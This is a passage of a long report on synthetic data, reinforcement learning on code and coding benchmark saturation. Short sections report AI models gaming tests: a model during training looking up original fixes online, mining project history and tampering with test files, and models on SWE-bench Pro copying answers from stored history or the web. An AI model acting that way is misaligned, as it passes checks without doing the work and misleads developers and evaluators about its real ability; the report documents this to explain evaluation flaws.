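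Rare patterns disappear first. Suppose a pattern occurs on average once in a million samples, and each model generates a million samples to train the next. Each set has a 37% chance of missing the pattern. A model trained without the pattern can't pass it on, so the loss is permanent.

Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original articles in this version of the experiment. When they kept a random 10% of the articles in each round, performance fell only slightly. The second version is closer to what frontier developers do, since they have no reason to throw away their human-written data.

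In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if machine-written data replaces the old training data or is added to it. They trained small models on 470 million tokens of children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss rose with each round. When they were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger training set does not explain this, because equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still made the models worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests whether successive models can preserve what is in a fixed starting set, whoever wrote it.

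They also proved the difference for a simple linear model. If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, round i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, the total error stays bounded. In their experiments with image models, though, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it.

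Other theoretical work seems to contradict this. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to nothing, and that larger models can suffer more. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share shrinks to nothing. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse is arbitrarily fast.

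*Position* (2025) argues that part of the dispute is about what counts as model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mix of real and synthetic data with the same total amount of real data, and finds that the mix does worse. A developer short of human text doesn't have that much real data, so the useful comparison is between the available human text alone, repeated as often as it helps, and the same text with synthetic data added.

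Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The new model had a lower loss than the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. They tested only one round of this, but the result shows that a model can learn something useful from the output of a model no larger than itself.

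### Rewritten text and tested code

Developers often have a model rewrite human documents in another form, as Alibaba did for the Qwen coding model, and rarely let it write freely. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested what share of a training set should be such rewrites in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. In their first experiment, human text was plentiful and an existing model, SmolLM2, did the rewriting. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% in small runs to 32% in a run of 10²² operations that trained a model of 22 billion parameters. That model's loss on a broad set of texts was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for one trained on human text alone.

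The new model beat the rewriter, SmolLM2, on 10 of 16 kinds of text after about a tenth as much training computation, so the rewriter did not set a firm limit on what the new model could learn. On code, the new model did much worse than the rewriter. The best training set for code in these experiments consisted entirely of rewrites, which cut the loss from 1.04 to 0.53. This is probably because SmolLM2 had trained on large code collections, while the human text was educational web pages. Much of the gain probably came from human code that reached the new model through the rewriter, so the rewrites would not bring that gain to a developer who had already used that code.

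The second experiment by Roberts and colleagues is closer to a real shortage. They started with only 5 billion tokens of human text and used it to train a rewriter the same size as the final model. They also showed the rewriter 1,000 examples of a stronger model rewriting documents. The rewriter then turned the text into mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. It could add little information that the original text lacked.

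Adding these rewrites worked better than repeating the human text at every model size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best mixture was 13% rewrites when there was enough computing for three passes over the human text, and 71% when there was enough for 24. On code, some mixture with rewrites beat human text alone at every computing budget, as measured by the loss on correct answers to programming exercises. That loss doesn't measure how many working programs the models could write. In a further test with a different collection of web text, rewrites in the first experiment's style still helped, but by less.

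Some developers already use synthetic code on a larger scale. The training data in *daVinci-LLM* includes about 171 billion tokens of synthetic text and code, alongside more than twice as much human-written code. The developers filtered it with automatic checks, such as whether Python code parses. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens and reports that synthetic code can complement ordinary code, especially in smaller models.

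Model-written code, unlike prose, can be checked by running it, but filtering can considerably reduce the amount left for training. *ExecVerify* (2026) describes a training set of short programs with inputs. The developers ran 239,992 model-written examples and discarded those that crashed, took too long or gave unsuitable output, which left 201,537, or 84%. They kept 80% of a further 239,466 examples with altered inputs. They then removed examples that were too easy for a small model, leaving 119,358, a quarter of the two batches combined.

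Running a program shows whether it crashes, but checking that it does what someone wanted takes tests, which models often write too. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), a strong model wrote both the solutions and the tests for a training set of 70,000 examples. A wrong test can let a faulty program through or reject a correct one. As the title suggests, the supply of generated code then matters less than the ability to check it. The same difficulty arises when models learn directly from test results.

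### The distance to frontier training

The table gives the largest model and the largest amount of distinct data in each set of pre-training experiments, though the two did not always come from the same run. For comparison, DeepSeek-V4's larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

| Experiments | Largest model, parameters | Most distinct data, tokens | DeepSeek-V4's data is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
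| Luo and colleagues, code | 6.4 billion | 567 billion | 58 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, repetition | 8.7 billion | 178 billion | 185 times |
| Chai and Xiong, repetition | 2 billion | 108 billion | 300 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues, repetition | 2.2 billion | 6 billion | 5,500 times |
| Roberts and colleagues, scarce data | 3 billion | 5 billion | 6,600 times |
| Kim and colleagues, ensembles | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion | 21,000 times |
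| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, collapse | 125 million | 470 million | 70,000 times |
| Xu and colleagues, hidden tokens | 1.4 billion | 400 million | 83,000 times |

Scaling laws are meant for extrapolating across such large gaps, and they have worked across smaller ones. Roberts and colleagues used runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations to predict the loss of their 22-billion-parameter model to within 1.1%, though its training run was 33 times larger than any used for the fit. DeepSeek-V4's larger model took about 1,000 times as many operations as that 22-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues' projection that their gains will persist requires a longer extrapolation, because it is based on four dataset sizes between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

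## Training experiments with reinforcement learning on code

Reinforcement learning on code depends more on gradable tasks than on unused text, so it could make up for a data shortage if it keeps improving models at an affordable price. Published experiments show gains continuing over thousands of training steps, but each gain takes much more computing than the last.

### One training step

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes the training procedure for software tasks. Each task is a copy of a real project from just before a programmer fixed a problem, packaged with the software it needs to run. The model works on the problem as an agent, and when it stops or runs out of turns, a grader runs the project's tests. The model must pass the tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, without breaking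 those that passed both times.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) give the usual calculation for comparing the model's attempts at a task:

advantage of attempt i = reward of attempt i − average reward of all attempts at the task

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Microsoft AI gives every token in an attempt the same credit, including any useless detours on the way to a correct patch, so training needs many attempts to sort out which steps helped.

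Microsoft AI uses the programmer's own fix only to confirm that the grader accepts a correct solution, and the model never imitates it. One task can also yield a lot of training material, since 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each come to about 256,000 tokens. This loosens the data limit for code in particular, because many software projects already come with tests, while most open-ended work has no automatic check.

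### Practice tasks from existing projects

Developers still need tasks, most of which they make from public code. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes 50,000 tasks produced by altering working Python projects so that some of their tests fail. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that provides a continuing supply of new tasks by collecting real problems that programmers have solved. Its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 programming languages.

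Most pull requests are unsuitable as training tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million, of which 8.6 million included tests and about 806,000 were also linked to a description of the problem. They dropped the least active projects, then had an agent work out how to install each remaining project and run its tests. After they removed vague and unstable tasks, 32,079 were left, or one for every 920 original pull requests. Running the agent's model cost about $1,900, or six cents per finished task, and building the environments also took 26,400 hours of machine time.

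Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests and kept 4.87 million that had tests, a linked problem and changes to fewer than 15 files. Its agent built working environments for 2.08 million of these, and 265,617 passed all the later checks.

| Collection | Origin of the tasks | Tasks | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-smith* | Faults added to working code | 50,000 | 128 |
| Badertdinov and colleagues | Past fixes | 32,079 | 3,617 |
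| Microsoft AI | Past fixes | 265,617 | 94,044 |

More effort would recover some of the rejected material. Badertdinov and colleagues let their agent try each project once, and it succeeded on about 20%. In a separate test on 103 projects, the best version succeeded on 27% of them in one try and 63% in ten. They also had a model write descriptions for pull requests with no linked problem, which produced more than 120,000 extra tasks. Of the 509 of these descriptions they checked, 23% revealed some detail of the solution and 2.4% revealed the solution itself.

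Faulty tasks are harder to deal with than a shortage of tasks. When a test rejects correct code, training pushes the model away from a good solution. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven leading models on 300 of their tasks and found that some tests required function names the description never mentioned, and some descriptions relied on web pages the model might not be able to open. They used a model to flag tasks with such faults. Within three tries, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of a sample of clean tasks and 6% of a similar sample of flagged ones.

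Badertdinov and colleagues chose a prompt to screen automatically for vague descriptions. Most of the descriptions it flagged were vague, but it flagged only about a tenth of those that human reviewers had marked as vague.

Models also find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. Microsoft AI found its model looking up the original fix online, searching the project's stored history for it and tampering with the tests. The company restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored altered test files before grading, but it says some kinds of tampering are still hard to prevent.

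### Whether good tasks could run short

Tasks become less useful for training as models improve. If all the attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds half the time will almost always get a mixed result. At a 95% success rate, all 16 attempts succeed 44% of the time, and at 99%, 85% of the time. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks.

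Training runs can also use up tasks quickly. The experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 problems per training step. At that rate, a developer who used each task only once, as Cursor does, would exhaust Microsoft AI's collection in about 520 steps, whereas Microsoft AI's own training ran for thousands.

The number of tasks may matter less than their variety. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of environments (the projects, tools and tests that a model works with), tasks, and attempts per task. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a power law to the part that training can remove. For software tasks and a model with 8 billion parameters, the fit implies that doubling the number of environments removes about 24% of that part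 (exponent 0.39), doubling the tasks removes 15% (0.24), and doubling the attempts removes 7% (0.10).

Most of the benefit from new environments came from new projects, rather than from new tools or test formats within existing projects. He and colleagues trained fairly small models, and their software environments came from only 11 projects. The researchers claim only the order of the exponents, not their exact values. If the order holds for frontier models, then 50,000 tasks from 128 projects are much less useful for training than the number of tasks suggests, and varied projects could run short before tasks do.

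A comparison in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) fits with this. Training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection of real tasks. The models imitated worked solutions, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. He and colleagues also found that synthetic material began to do harm above about nine synthetic environments per real environment, and above only 1.4 synthetic attempts per real attempt.

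In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warned that developers might struggle to find or generate enough varied problems. A large industry now sells them. According to SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta superintelligence*, the three biggest suppliers of human data and training environments each have annual revenue above $1 billion, and several companies barely a year old have around $100 million. So good tasks are already expensive, and they could well become the main constraint on this kind of training. But developers can pay people to make more of them, which they can't do with old public code.

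### Diminishing returns and the S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how scores rise with computing. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held back from training, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling and C is the amount of computing used. C_mid is the amount of computing that brings half of the possible gain from R₀ to A. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and the curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of C. If B is 1, a run reaches 75% of its possible gain at three times C_mid, 90% at nine times and 96% at 27 times.

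Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Most of their experiments used mathematics problems, though some combined mathematics and code.

The ceiling is specific to the model, the training method and the set of problems. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision. A different formula for turning rewards into parameter changes, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. So when a training run levels off, a better method may still improve the same model further.

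Sometimes a training run just needs to go on longer. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model appeared to have plateaued, but another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment) raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Early results reveal little about where the ceiling is. Using results from 200 steps of training, Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped curve and a log-linear one, in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the computing. A model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened out on several benchmarks. Both curves were less reliable for coding benchmarks than for mathematics.

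Two large developers report log-linear gains. Microsoft AI says its method sustains them over thousands of steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern on the training problems and smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen. Neither company found a ceiling in the range it published, but log-linear growth still means diminishing returns. If one doubling of compute adds two points, the next two points require twice as much additional compute.

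Cursor's small experiment suggested that the returns from reinforcement learning also depend on pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training small models on chess games and then applying reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. A model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. But the best share of computing to use for reinforcement learning grew with the total amount of computing, from 5% to 32% for one chess model, because extra pre-training also had diminishing returns.

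### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning may only make a model better at producing solutions it could already find occasionally, in which case pre-training limits what it can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k for a large k shows how many it can solve at all.

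Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%, because the original model would nearly always solve the second problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. In one mathematics test with a model of 32 billion parameters, the original was about 9% ahead at k = 128. The programming results are especially good evidence about what the models can do, because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a mathematics problem but is very unlikely to pass a full set of program tests by luck.

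Longer training produced some counterexamples. In ProRL, a 2025 study, Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for roughly 2,000 steps. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), this training extended what the model could solve on puzzles where the original model did badly. The same paper describes a stronger case, in which a 4-billion-parameter model never fully solved any of a family of artificial programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 of them, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

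Later studies found both effects. Cheng and colleagues mostly saw pass@1 rise and pass@1024 fall, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, pass@1024 moved in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the other after training on mathematics plus code. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made on hard puzzles, yet pass@16 barely rose for the larger models. Meta reports log-linear gains in both pass@1 and pass@16, though only on problems used in training.

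Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that models used in 16 answers to each question before training and 16 after. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's answers to that question. In one programming problem, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after training used binary search, which is much faster.

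None of this proves that training created a new method, because 16 or even 1,024 attempts can easily miss one that the original model rarely uses. A method it uses once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of turning up in 1,024. If training raises that frequency to one in 100, the method will almost certainly turn up in the same number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing the frequencies of existing methods is enough to raise or lower pass@k.

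For long programming tasks, the distinction may not matter much in practice, because gains in reliability compound. Increasing the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from about one in 38,000 to more than a third. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the limit, there was still plenty of room to improve, because all six training methods they compared left pass@1 far below the original model's pass@256.

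### A scale-up that can happen only once

The strongest reason to expect a slowdown is cost. Reinforcement learning started as a very small part of training, so developers could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Ord made this case in late 2025 in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. The table extends his arithmetic, with pre-training compute held fixed.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pre-training | Total computing after a tenfold increase |
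|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising a score from 20% to 80% on a mathematics benchmark takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Letting the finished model reason for longer achieves the same gain with about 100 times as much computing at the time of use. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training by July 2025. Ord expected only one or two more jumps from cheap increases in reinforcement learning.

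Epoch AI had made a similar argument earlier in 2025. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and used ten times as much computing for its reinforcement learning. That pace would mean a thousandfold increase in a year, while total training computing was growing only about fourfold. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the total, it could grow no faster than the total did. If each tenfold increase in computing brings the same gain, slowing from thousandfold to fourfold growth a year would cut the yearly gain from reinforcement learning by about 80%.

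This calculation assumes that extra computing produced most of the gains and that training methods stay the same. Epoch AI acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have contributed more. Khatri and colleagues' higher ceilings came partly from better methods, and He and colleagues got up to 1.7 times as much from the same computing with a better mix of environments, tasks and attempts. Developers are still expanding this stage. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying that it greatly increased both the computing for coding tasks and the variety of environments. The argument is stronger evidence for a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning than for a plateau in programming ability.

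Some forecasters expected the effect to show up in time horizons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that the faster growth of 2025 might have been a one-time bump around the release of o3. In early 2026, when time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, another forecaster predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. By December 2026, broad measures of capability showed continued or faster progress instead of a slowdown, though the forecast extended through 2027.

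## Scores on coding benchmarks

If programming ability levels off, benchmark scores should level off too. For two years the most closely watched benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it rose quickly, slowed in late 2025 and then climbed almost to 100%. Faulty tests and memorised answers distort these scores so much that neither the slowdown nor the later climb is a good guide to how fast models were improving. Scores on newer, harder benchmarks are still rising, though most of these benchmarks have a short history.

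### How SWE-bench Verified works

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Grading works the same way as for Microsoft AI's training tasks, and the model never sees the tests.

Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so some tests reject other correct fixes. One task in the original SWE-bench required a warning in the exact words programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for such faults. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

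OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the old set of tasks and 33.2% on the new one, so changing the tasks doubled the score of the same model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) collected the later scores in the table from developers and independent testers.

| Date | Model | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% |
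| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

### The slow stretch and OpenAI's audit

In February 2026 OpenAI put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. Stanford HAI's highest figure for the same month is about 77%, and the gap between the two sources is more than half the size of that six-month gain. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests caused the slow gains.

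OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. The most common fault was tests that required a detail a correct solution need not have. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

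Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest legitimate score was about 84%, and the best models in February 2026 scored within three points of that.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered of each task, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from one fix. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it gives no estimate of how many points this added to their scores.

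Memory is particularly useful on faulty tasks because it can supply details missing from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had added a parameter with that name.

The 97% score from July 2026 is hard to explain without something of this kind. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks, so even if it solved all 418 outside the faulty group, it must also have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. A very good programmer might guess some of the hidden requirements, so the score doesn't prove that the model relied on memory. But it does mean the jump from 81% to 97% can't be taken as a measure of improved skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page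 now labels it "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. In February 2026 OpenAI found much less contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

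In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated each one by running the code and reading the project, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

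That estimate implies a noise ceiling of about 70%, a figure that Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, attributes to OpenAI. Yet the best score is ten points higher. One reason is that some broken tasks can still be passed, because their tests are so incomplete that they accept unfinished work. The engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The 30% estimate may also somewhat overstate the share of unsolvable tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%.

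Models can also look up answers during the test. According to Hyrax, Cursor found that 63% of the successful solutions by one version of Claude Opus 4.8 came from the project's stored history or the public web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports that it saw agents do the same and blocked these routes in its own version of the test. It warns that stronger models may find other routes.

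Even legitimate scores depend on the agent software, the program that lets a model read files and run commands. CAIS measured GPT-5.4 at 50.5% with a simple command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's agent software, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For the smallest version of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's software raised the score by almost 15 points. If two successive models run on different software, the difference between their scores may be a poor measure of how much the models themselves differ.

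### How steady progress can look like a plateau

Even on a perfect benchmark, a model that improves at a steady pace gains fewer and fewer points as it approaches 100%. The odds of success are therefore a useful measure. They equal p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved. A model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1, and one that solves 85% has odds of about 5.7.

Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to 14 SWE-bench Verified scores from October 2024 to July 2026 and found that the odds of solving a task grew about 5.8-fold a year. The fit accounts for 78% of the variation. The scores come from different testers and include contaminated tasks, so the 5.8 figure is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement of the true pace.

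If a model starts at 50%, its success rate after t years is

p = 5.8ᵗ / (1 + 5.8ᵗ)

On a benchmark with a noise ceiling of 70%, the reported score is 0.7 × p. The last column of the table adds a real slowdown, in which the odds grow 5.8-fold in the first year but only double in each later year.

| Year | Steady pace, no faulty tasks | Steady pace, 70% ceiling | Slowdown after year 1, 70% ceiling |
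|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 97% | 68% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 70% | 67% |

At a steady pace of improvement, the yearly gains on the sound benchmark are 35, 12 and 2 points. On the faulty one they are 25, 8 and 2, and the score stops rising while nearly a third of the tasks still seem to be beyond the model. Someone who didn't know about the faulty tasks could easily take this for a plateau.

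The real slowdown produces a similar curve. A score of 67% in the third year would fit either slowing progress with a benchmark ceiling of 70% or steady progress with a ceiling of about 67.5%. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro imply ceilings of 66% and 73%, so nobody knows its ceiling precisely enough to tell the two cases apart. Scores near the ceiling are therefore weak evidence for either slowing or steady progress.

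The same calculation shows that the apparent slowdown in the slow half-year on SWE-bench Verified is compatible with no change of pace. Counting all tasks, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% means that the odds grew 1.4-fold. If all 82 faulty tasks were unsolvable, models went from solving 90% of the sound tasks to solving 97%, and the odds grew 3.5-fold. Growth of 5.8-fold a year is about 2.4-fold in six months, which falls between these two figures.

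### How contamination can hide a slowdown

Contamination usually comes up as a reason to think that models are less able than their scores suggest. It can also distort the trend. If a model answers a share m of the tasks from memory and solves a share p of the others, its score is

score = m + (1 − m) × p

Suppose that p stays at 60% for three model generations while m rises from 0% to 10% and then 20%. The scores are 60%, 64% and 68%, which looks like steady progress even though the models' skill hasn't changed. This is a realistic worry for any public benchmark, because copies of the tasks and discussions of the solutions accumulate on the web, and later models can train on them. The six-point gain on SWE-bench Verified could in principle have come entirely from memorized solutions.

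If the share of memorised tasks stays the same, contamination makes real gains look smaller. With 30% of tasks memorised, a ten-point improvement on the others raises the overall score by only seven points.

Removing access to the answers can also create a false decline. Cursor measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 87.1% when it could reach the answers and 73.0% when it couldn't. If a later model scored 80% under the stricter conditions, a chart that compared it with the earlier 87.1% would show a fall of seven points, when the model had improved by seven. A trend is reliable only if the old and new models ran under the same conditions.

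### Which benchmarks last longer

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both lost much of their usefulness within two years of release, which is not unusual. Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that delay saturation by checking whether the age, size, format and origin of their 60 benchmarks were associated with high saturation.

Age and the number of tasks had the most consistent effects. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference is small and, on its own, not statistically significant. The 43% may be more striking, since it means new benchmarks often become saturated soon after people start to rely on them.

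Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index uses a standard error that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If a benchmark with an index of 0.70 had four times as many tasks and the same scores, its index would fall to 0.49. A larger test distinguishes close models better, but it doesn't give them more room to improve.

Keeping the test data private made no clear difference to saturation. But the study included only eight private benchmarks, and a private benchmark still saturates if models can really solve its tasks, so secrecy may still help against contamination. Questions with open-ended answers saturated about as fast as multiple-choice ones.

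Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and age is hard to separate from the other features.

### Scores on tests with room left

Several newer coding tests rely on experts. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, wrote tasks and grading rules for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the test has 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro.

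A harder version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), followed in October. Its reference solutions change on average 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The score combines many graded requirements, and a solution that fails an essential one gets zero. Some requirements are unstated but reasonable, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the description mentions only one place. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted, so a memorised fix may not be enough.

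Cognition gives the scores of eight models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
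| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

All eight models scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1, but the same models were 28 points apart on version 2.0. The older version hardly showed the differences between them, so anyone looking only at its scores might have thought that developers were converging on a limit of about 50%.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest score in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is 3.6 points above the October leader, but two scores two weeks apart don't establish a trend.

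MirrorCode covers a longer period. Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and presented the full version in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and look at sample tests, but it has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of these are hidden, which prevents a model from passing with a simple table of expected answers.

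Claude Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode at release with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate from MirrorCode's developers that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. By that estimate, the odds of success roughly tripled in a year.

On SWE-bench Pro, the odds of solving a task grew about 13-fold in eight months. Looked-up answers may explain some of the difference from MirrorCode, but the mix of tasks also matters. When tasks are about equally hard, a modest improvement can let a model solve many more of them. MirrorCode's programs range from small utilities to large, complex systems, so the same improvement raises the score less.

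Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

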